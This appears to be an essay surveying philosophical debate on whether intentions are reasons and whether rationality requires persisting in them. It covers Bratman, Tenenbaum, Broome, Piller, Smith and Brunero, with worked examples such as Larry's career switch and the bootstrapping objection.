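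Bratman's solution is that people who govern their lives over time have doing so as an *end*, something they care about for its own sake. If this end matters enough to you, it can change your standpoint at the party, so that you now favour stopping at one glass. Howard Sobel had suggested that people might simply value being steadfast, but Bratman thinks this comes too close to valuing a tidy mind for its own sake. Thomas Kelly had suggested that it can be sensible to care about keeping your past efforts from being in vain. That may be true, but you might have made no effort yet beyond deciding this morning.

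Self-governance as an end doesn't require you to govern yourself as much as possible, which would count against taking a nap. This end applies only when you are already carrying out a plan and could follow through while still acting from your own standpoint. It also doesn't support drinking Kavka's toxin. Bratman keeps his no-regret condition here because, he argues, such a plan extends to your later reflection on what you did.

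The argument may still not show that the young man in Sartre's example has most reason to stay with his mother. He may count his concern for governing his life in favour of staying, but as with Chang's pie and sorbet, an extra point in favour of one option needn't make it the better one. Bratman admits this. He can say that the young man governs his life less well if he leaves, but he can't always say that leaving goes against the balance of the young man's reasons.

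Someone who abandons a plan may lose only some of her self-governance. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law, for example, keeps her larger plan of getting a degree. If she has good reason to think tort law would be much better for her, sticking to criminal law would just be stubborn.

### How much persistence does rationality require?

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, describes a lighter case of shuffling. Larry could become a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father. Neither is better, they aren't equally good, and a difference of $200 wouldn't settle the matter. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200. The next day, having learned nothing new, he decides to be a stay-at-home father instead, for which he needs a $200 instructional DVD.

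A *persistence requirement* is a requirement of rationality to keep one's intentions unless something justifies dropping them. Bratman defends a strong version, Sarah Paul, Ferrero and Broome accept weaker ones, and Tenenbaum thinks there is no such requirement.

| | When you may drop an intention | Larry's switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | When your reasons better support an alternative | Irrational |
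| Paul | As Bratman says, but only as advice to follow often enough | Acceptable if he seldom does this |
| Ferrero | When you have adequate reason for an alternative | Permissible |
| Broome | When you have reopened the question, or think the act is done or impossible | Permissible if he reconsidered |
| Tenenbaum | Whenever you like, as far as the intention itself is concerned | Permissible |

Bratman claims that if you drop an intention without a better alternative, something has gone wrong in that part of your thinking. This fault is separate from that of someone who switches so often that he achieves nothing. He doesn't claim that dropping the intention is always irrational all things considered, since a demon might threaten to destroy the world unless you do it.

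In "Diachronic Incontinence Is a Problem in Moral Philosophy" (2014), Paul thinks that people who commit themselves have to see themselves as bound by something like Bratman's requirement, but not that it binds them every time. They need to follow it often enough to keep their ability to make effective commitments, and dropping a plan now and then can be a valuable kind of spontaneity. This seems sensible in Larry's case, though it is a little awkward to regard yourself as bound by a rule you know is only good advice.

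Ferrero's test for relying on a past decision is whether you would reach the same conclusion again. In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) points out that the test gives no guidance when reasons leave a choice open, because you might decide differently each time. Ferrero thinks you merely select an option in such cases, and your selection constrains you later only if it has changed the situation. Larry's purchase changes his situation, but $200 isn't enough to make football the better choice.

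Broome's requirement mainly rules out losing an intention without noticing. Larry violates it if he forgets about football, but not if he reconsiders and chooses fatherhood.

Tenenbaum doubts that even forgetting an intention is irrational. Suppose a driver will come to 50 junctions where left and right are equally good. Making all the decisions on the road would tire her, so she makes them beforehand, though she expects to remember only 40. If forgetting an intention were irrational, and she had a reason to avoid being irrational, the 10 decisions she will forget would count at least slightly against planning ahead, which seems absurd.

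Altner thinks Broome's requirement is too weak, and uses Sartre's example of the student, whom he calls Paula, to show why. In the morning she intends to join the Free French, but by evening she regrets leaving her mother, so she reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning she feels she is betraying her political ideals, and reconsiders again. She could continue like this until it was too late to do either, without violating Broome's requirement.

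Paula might notice what she is losing through all this and decide not to reconsider any more. But if her mother then became so ill that Paula clearly ought to stay with her, and Paula still intended not to reconsider, that intention would keep her on the wrong course. Altner regards this as another form of bootstrapping.

He proposes that you should reconsider a decision only if your new information would have changed your overall assessment had you known it when you first deliberated. The mother's illness would have changed Paula's assessment, so she should reconsider when she learns of it. A feeling of regret that gives her no new information isn't grounds for reconsidering. Larry has no new information, so he shouldn't have reopened the question. This seems a reasonable rule about when to reconsider, but it doesn't make football a better choice for Larry if he has already reopened the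 question.

### Tenenbaum's case against persistence requirements

Tenenbaum calls his view *minimalism*. He thinks that what you are doing and what you judge you ought to do can place rational requirements on you, but that a mere intention for the future adds none of its own.

One of his arguments changes Larry's story. The day after he buys the ball and net, Larry answers the phone and thinks he hears his manager say that he has been dropped from the squad. He gives up on football, as anyone would. A moment later he learns that the caller was his cousin, who was talking about buying ear drops in Riyadh. Football is still open to him, but he decides without further thought to be a stay-at-home father.

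Larry hasn't violated a persistence requirement this time, because he had good grounds for believing that his plan had become impossible. Yet Tenenbaum thinks Larry seems neither more nor less rational than in the original story. If so, dropping the intention wasn't what made his behaviour look foolish there. Defenders of persistence requirements could reply that the two stories don't seem alike, because in this one Larry gave up his plan through an understandable mistake, whereas in the original he simply abandoned it.

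Tenenbaum also imagines Larry looking back on a happy life as a father. Larry was right about what that life would be like, and he knows that a football career would have been neither better nor worse, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. Switching repeatedly would clearly be irrational, as it would be for someone who kept paying to change courses, but it doesn't follow that he shouldn't have switched once. Similarly, you will make a fool of yourself if you accept every drink at a party, but that doesn't mean you should refuse them all.

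This diagnosis is plausible if shuffling is a problem because of its bad effects. It doesn't fully answer Bratman, who thinks that Larry has failed to govern his life over time even if he never switches again. Tenenbaum briefly replies that self-governance is only one of the things people care about, so it could give Larry a reason to stick with football without requiring him to. Bratman's admission about non-comparable options strengthens this reply, since even that reason may not settle the choice.

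Tenenbaum also sees no reason why it should be irrational to neglect the means to a plan that you could have dropped without being irrational. Suppose you decide to spend a holiday in Paris when London would be just as good, and you don't buy a ticket. You don't go to Paris whether you neglected the means or dropped the plan, and if you are doing nothing else towards the trip, it is hard to tell which you did.

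This threatens the puzzle about Cullity's concertgoer, who decides to go but never books, because she may have stopped intending to go. But if she keeps the evening free and tells her friends she will be there, she does seem to intend to go. Tenenbaum allows that she must either book or give up the plan, but he would explain this by what she loses by keeping a plan she can't carry out. This explanation is weaker if she loses nothing by keeping it.

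A later defence of the strong requirement abandons Bratman's argument and starts from the point of view of someone making a decision. When your reasons leave a choice open, you decide in order to settle it. If you thought you could switch to the other option at any time without a better reason, you wouldn't regard the question as settled. So deciding commits you to keeping to your choice unless your reasons come to favour something else. On this view, you can't make a decision and opt out of the requirement, just as you can't form a belief and opt out of caring whether it is true.

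This explains why Larry can't sensibly think, "I'm going to be a footballer, unless I happen to pick something else tomorrow." It is less convincing for ordinary decisions, such as having a burrito for lunch. You may decide on a burrito and stop thinking about it, while knowing that you might change your mind on a whim. A defender could say that wanting a change is itself a reason to go somewhere else. But if a whim can count as a better reason, people will seldom violate the strong requirement.

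### What people do when a goal loses its advantage

In "Intention Beyond Desire" (*Cognition*, 2023), Shaozhe Cheng and colleagues tested whether people stick to their goals. Participants played navigation games on a two-dimensional map with two equally desirable destinations. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed them off course and made the other destination the better choice. A model that always planned the best route from its current position would then switch, but people tended to carry on towards their original destination.

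Suppose the drift leaves you seven steps from the destination you were heading for and five steps from the other. Carrying on would take two more steps than switching. You can switch without violating any of the persistence requirements. Even Bratman's allows it when your reasons better support an alternative, as they do here.

It might still be reasonable to carry on if working out a new route takes more effort than walking two extra steps. Or people might have a habit of finishing what they start, which is useful in general but not in this game. To find out whether they were being rational, we would have to know how much effort reconsidering took, and we can't learn that by comparing them with a model that recalculates its route effortlessly. The result is also compatible with there being no persistence requirement. Tenenbaum agrees that intentions normally last until people act on them,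 and that this makes them useful for settling questions in advance. He denies only that it is irrational to drop one.

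## Whether the objection proves what it claims, 2013 onward

Most of the accounts so far take the bootstrapping objection for granted and look for a substitute for reasons that come from intentions. Piller questioned the objection itself in 2013. Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, complained that philosophers repeat the objection more often than they defend it. Neither tries to prove that intentions are reasons. Piller is attracted to the view that all reasons depend on a person's state of mind, and wants to remove the objection as an obstacle to it.

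Whether the objection succeeds depends on what it is supposed to refute. If someone claims that every intention is a reason, one counterexample is enough, and the man who decides to poison his uncle seems to be one. But he is not a counterexample to the more cautious claim that an intention is a reason when it has a decent end and results from sound deliberation.

### Beliefs as reasons

Broome also applies the objection to beliefs, arguing that you can't add to your evidence just by believing something. Piller thinks this begs the question, and explains why with a sporting example. You believe that team B lacks confidence, and that team A wins by a big margin against teams that lack confidence. Does your belief about team B add to your evidence that team A will win by a big margin?

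Whether Broome's conclusion follows depends on what counts as evidence. If your evidence is only what you know, merely believing something adds nothing to it. If your evidence is all the facts you are aware of, a true belief can add to it. If your evidence for a conclusion is whichever of your beliefs make it more likely, your belief about team B adds to it. Broome's conclusion follows only if evidence is what you know, but then we have already assumed that mere beliefs don't count.

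This is a fair criticism of the argument, though Broome's conclusion may still be true. If you had bet on team A and so talked yourself into thinking that team B was demoralised, few people would say that you now had more evidence.

Broome also argues that if beliefs were reasons, every belief would be a reason for itself. Piller answers with probability theory. On a Bayesian view, which treats belief as a matter of degree, smoke is evidence of fire because fire is more likely if there is smoke. When you become more confident that there is smoke, a rule due to Richard Jeffrey tells you how confident to be that there is a fire:

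new P(fire) = P(fire | smoke) × new P(smoke) + P(fire | no smoke) × new P(no smoke)

Suppose you think a fire is 80% likely if there is smoke and 10% likely if there isn't. If you are 20% confident there is smoke, you should be 24% confident there is a fire. If you then smell something and become 70% confident there is smoke, your confidence in a fire should rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 59%.

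If we put smoke in both places in the rule, we get 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3, which is the 70% you started with, because smoke is certain if there is smoke and impossible if there isn't. Under this rule, a belief can never raise its own probability. If a reason for a belief must be able to make you more confident of it, no belief is a reason for itself, even if beliefs are reasons for other beliefs.

Piller doesn't apply this calculation to intentions. A similar condition might be that a reason for an intention must be able to move you towards having it, which an intention you already have can't do for itself. That would stop intentions from supporting themselves. But on McHugh and Way's view, which identifies reasons to act with reasons to intend, the condition would also stop intentions from being reasons for the intended acts.

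Piller admits that a narrower worry, which he takes from Kolodny, is harder to answer. If being convinced that you ought to do something made it true that you ought to do it, nobody could be wrong about what they ought to do. He considers this a serious drawback, and doesn't explain what role such convictions should have instead.

### Evil and akratic intentions

Smith considers four arguments that philosophers might mean when they appeal to bootstrapping. One is that if intentions were reasons, someone who intended to act wrongly would have a reason to do so, which is absurd.

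He replies that people often have reasons to act wrongly. If a gunman is shooting at a crowd and you are morally obliged to rush him, you still have a strong reason to run away. We admire people who rush gunmen partly because they have such a good reason not to.

That is true, but your reason to run away comes from the danger, and you would have it whatever you decided. An objector can therefore agree that people sometimes have reasons to act wrongly, and still deny that deciding to poison an uncle provides one.

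Smith grants that in extreme cases, such as an ideologue's intention to commit genocide, the intention is no reason to act. But he thinks we can still say that an intention to help the global poor, reached by sound deliberation, is a reason to help them. He compares the objection to a familiar complaint about utilitarianism, that pleasure taken in genocide has no value. Few people think this complaint refutes utilitarianism on its own.

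His answer to Bratman's argument from akratic intentions is similar. If a tuba has fallen down the stairs and makes a horrible noise, you shouldn't conclude that all tubas do. An akratic intention likewise results from something going wrong in the agent. So if it isn't a reason, the natural explanation is that it is akratic, not that it is an intention.

Piller reaches much the same position using a different example. A philosopher believes that he is better than average, despite a long run of rejections. He reasons that better philosophers have better publication records in the end, so his luck must be about to change. The reasoning may be impeccable, but his optimism is no more reasonable than the belief it started from. Piller concludes that irrational beliefs and intentions should not count as reasons. To show that this isn't an arbitrary exception, he compares a reason to a lamp, which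 has to work before it can light anything.

He also considers an apparent counterexample. Suppose you drink nothing all day, for no purpose. Your thirst results from a silly decision, but it still gives you a reason to drink. He replies that thirst is special because we normally get rid of it, and drinking does that. We normally carry out our intentions, but if one is irrational, we can get rid of it just by dropping it.

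According to Piller, Bratman took a bolder position in 1981, accepting that an irrationally formed intention can be enough to make it rational to take the means to an end you shouldn't have. Piller sides with Broome against Bratman.

Limiting the claim to sound intentions avoids these counterexamples, but it also weakens the case for the claim. The idea that intentions are reasons was attractive because it seemed to explain what is wrong with people who neglect their own plans. If the akratic intention of Cullity's concertgoer gives her no reason, we need another explanation of her fault, such as Broome's requirement of coherence. Whatever explanation we choose will probably also apply to people who neglect sensible plans, and then it isn't clear why we need the reasons provided by sound intentions.

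Setting defective intentions aside also does nothing to answer White's argument about comparing ends, which applies to sound deliberation too.

### Errors in deliberation

Broome's traveller to Paris is neither wicked nor weak-willed, but he has found a mistake in his reasoning. Smith thinks a defender of bootstrapping can agree with Broome that the traveller should change his mind. Perhaps his intention is a reason to go, but discovering the mistake gives him a stronger reason to give up the intention and think again.

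This gives the right result at first. But if the traveller reconsiders and his intention still counts in favour of going, it could tip the balance again, which Broome found absurd. Smith can avoid this because he thinks you have to abandon an intention to reopen the question. But then the intention never affects the answer when someone is asking what to do.

Smith also thinks bad deliberation matters even when it happens to reach the right answer. He imagines deciding, while drunk, to go to France because he expects to become best friends with the singer Serge Gainsbourg and therefore a famous racing driver. He in fact ought to go, because he needs a holiday, flights are cheap and his friends will be there. He says that at that moment he still ought not to go, and should reconsider when sober.

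He certainly shouldn't trust his drunken reasoning. It is less clear that this changes whether he ought to go, because the flights are just as cheap and his friends will be just as pleased to see him. A friend who knew this could sensibly book him a seat while he sobered up.

In Smith's most interesting case, 51% of the weight of your reasons is against going to France and 49% is in favour. You deliberate well but make a tiny error about one reason, so you conclude that 50.1% is in favour and decide to go. The question is whether your decision has tipped the balance towards going.

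The objector says that forming an intention hasn't given you a reason to act. Smith replies that this is only an intuition, and that someone with the opposite intuition is in just as good a position. He thinks the question is whether a decision based on pretty good reasoning matters enough to count as a reason, and that our reactions to such close calls can't settle it.

Suppose you ask advice from a friend who knows all your reasons and has noticed your slip. Before you decided, she would have told you to stay at home. It is hard to see why she should now tell you to go, when the only new fact is that you got something slightly wrong. She might think the difference is too small to mention, but that is a reason for her to leave you alone, not a reason for you to go to France. Smith could insist that she ought to give your decision some weight, as she would if you had fallen in love with someone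 in Paris, but he would then have to explain what there is to respect in a decision you made only because of a slip.

Someone who thinks that only *soundly* formed intentions are reasons doesn't have to defend this decision, since it depends on an error. If she doesn't defend it, though, intentions could make a difference on fewer occasions. If you weighed everything correctly, your intention supports what you already had most reason to do. It can change what you ought to do only if your reasons were tied or something changes later.

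### Creating a reason out of nothing

Broome also asks how anyone could create a reason out of nothing. Smith calls this the "wizardry argument". Both Smith and Piller think it has little force by itself.

Piller distinguishes reasons from facts about what is a reason for what. You can make a promise, but you can't make it true that promises are reasons to do what you promised. If intentions were reasons, deciding to see a film would likewise create an intention, but not the fact that intentions count in favour of what we intend. Holton states the objection as the claim that we can't give ourselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it. Piller replaces "intending" with "promising", and the resulting claim sounds plainly wrong.

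This seems to dispose of the idea that bootstrapping would be a kind of magic. According to Smith, some ways of being related to an act, such as having promised to do it, give you a reason to do it, while others, such as being able to afford it, don't. We still have to find out whether intending is more like promising or more like being able to pay.

Smith suggests comparing intentions with loving and valuing. If you love someone, you have a reason to treat that person differently from other people, even if somebody else would have been a better match for you. If you stop loving them, you lose that reason. Smith also thinks that if you value counting blades of grass, you have some reason to count them, and other people have some reason to let you. These reasons come from your attitudes, though they can be outweighed.

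The comparison with love and promises is helpful, but both differ from decisions. You can't decide to fall in love, so love doesn't let you give yourself reasons whenever you like. You can decide to make a promise, but a promise gives another person a claim on you. A decision to see a film tonight is entirely up to you and concerns nobody else.

Smith also explains the reasons that love gives us by the principle that loving someone is valuable. Someone who thinks intentions give reasons would need a similar principle, and it is hard to see what is valuable about intending to see a film, apart from the value of seeing it. Bratman's appeal to self-governance might supply one, though it has its own difficulties.

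We also tend to have our values before we decide. If you value counting grass and decide to spend the morning at it, you had a reason to count before you decided. We can't tell from the example whether deciding gave you another reason.

Smith expects the comparison to favour bootstrapping, but he asks only that we suspend judgement about soundly formed intentions until someone has made the comparison properly.

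### Counting the same reasons twice

A more direct argument against the limited claim is that if you have deliberated soundly, you have already counted every reason you had, so counting the intention as well seems to mean counting some of them twice.

Suppose your reasons for ringing a colleague have a weight of 10 and your reasons against have a weight of 6, so you make a sound decision to ring. Then you learn something that adds 5 to the weight against. Changing your mind would be no trouble, and nobody is relying on you.

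| | For ringing | Against ringing | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| When you decide | 10 | 6 | Ring |
| After the news, if the intention adds nothing | 10 | 11 | Not ring |
| After the news, if the intention adds 2 | 12 | 11 | Ring |

The 10 already includes everything that made the decision sound. The extra 2 changes the answer only after the news, when it tips the balance toward keeping a decision that your other reasons no longer support.

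Piller mentions this worry in a note and says it isn't special to intentions. Counting the goodness of a holiday in addition to the sunshine and food that make it good would also be counting twice. We avoid this by counting one or the other, and he thinks we could do the same with intentions. That is right, but it concedes a lot. If the intention stands in for the reasons behind it, the total in favour of ringing is still 10, and after the news you ought not to ring. Broome could accept that intentions are reasons only in this sense without changing his mind about Paris.

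A defender who wants the extra 2 can say that you couldn't have counted your intention while you were deliberating, because it didn't exist yet. On this view the intention has a force of its own, as love does, that doesn't come from your reasons for forming it. Piller's lamp suggests why it might still matter whether the deliberation was sound. A lamp has to be in working order to give light, although the light doesn't come from its being in order. Similarly, a promise may fail to bind you if you made it under threat, but a free promise doesn't get its force from the absence of threats.

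So the double-counting charge isn't decisive. It does mean that the extra weight can't come from the merits of what you intend, and neither Piller nor Smith has said where it comes from.

### Brunero on ties

The objection is weakest when your reasons are exactly balanced, because sound deliberation has then weighed every reason and left the choice open. Piller asks what could make it rational to turn left instead of right in such a case, if not your decision to turn left. Smith thinks it perverse to suppose that deciding is no better than tossing a coin.

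Ties between options are a problem for philosophers who think, like Kiesewetter, that incoherence always reveals a faulty attitude. They have a theoretical motive for agreeing that intentions can break ties, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this would remove the problem. Suppose you intend to take the left of two equally good cans of beans. If your intention breaks the tie, you ought to intend to reach for that can, and you are at fault if you don't.

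Brunero rejects this use of intentions. In a 2007 article with the same main title as Broome's, he objected to the view that intentions provide reasons, and argued that the same objection applies to the view that they do so only in ties. He also rejected Scanlon's argument for tie-breaking, and suspected that philosophers accept the tie-breaking view because they confuse it with a similar but harmless one. In the abstract of a talk, "Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection", he announces a new version of the bootstrapping objection, again aimed at both views, but does not give the steps of the argument.

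One objection could apply to both. Suppose you settle on the left can and then, before you have moved, take the one on the right instead. If your intention had tipped the balance of reasons toward the left can, you would have done something you ought not to have done. That is difficult to believe when the cans are equally good and nothing has happened outside your head. Smith would presumably call this another bare intuition, but it doesn't depend on wickedness, weakness or error, so he can't set it aside as he did the others.

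Brunero does think that intentions make a difference to how our reasons apply. *Might intentions be reasons*, a blog post from 2009, quotes his account. Suppose that becoming a lawyer and becoming a doctor are both reasonable ends. You have a reason to carry out either plan in full, but sitting the law school entrance exam and doing nothing else would be a waste of time. If you intend to become a lawyer, there is some assurance that you will do the rest, so your reason for the whole plan, which you had before you decided, now transfers to the exam.

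*Might intentions be reasons* suggests that intentions could still be reasons for something larger, so that intending to go to law school perhaps gives you more reason than before to plan on being a lawyer. A reader of the post offers a simpler case, in which you intend to buy a textbook at a certain shop today and so have a reason to buy another book there that you won't need for two weeks. But your reason to buy the second book today is that you will probably be in the shop anyway. You would have the same reason if a friend were dragging you there and you hadn't decided to go.
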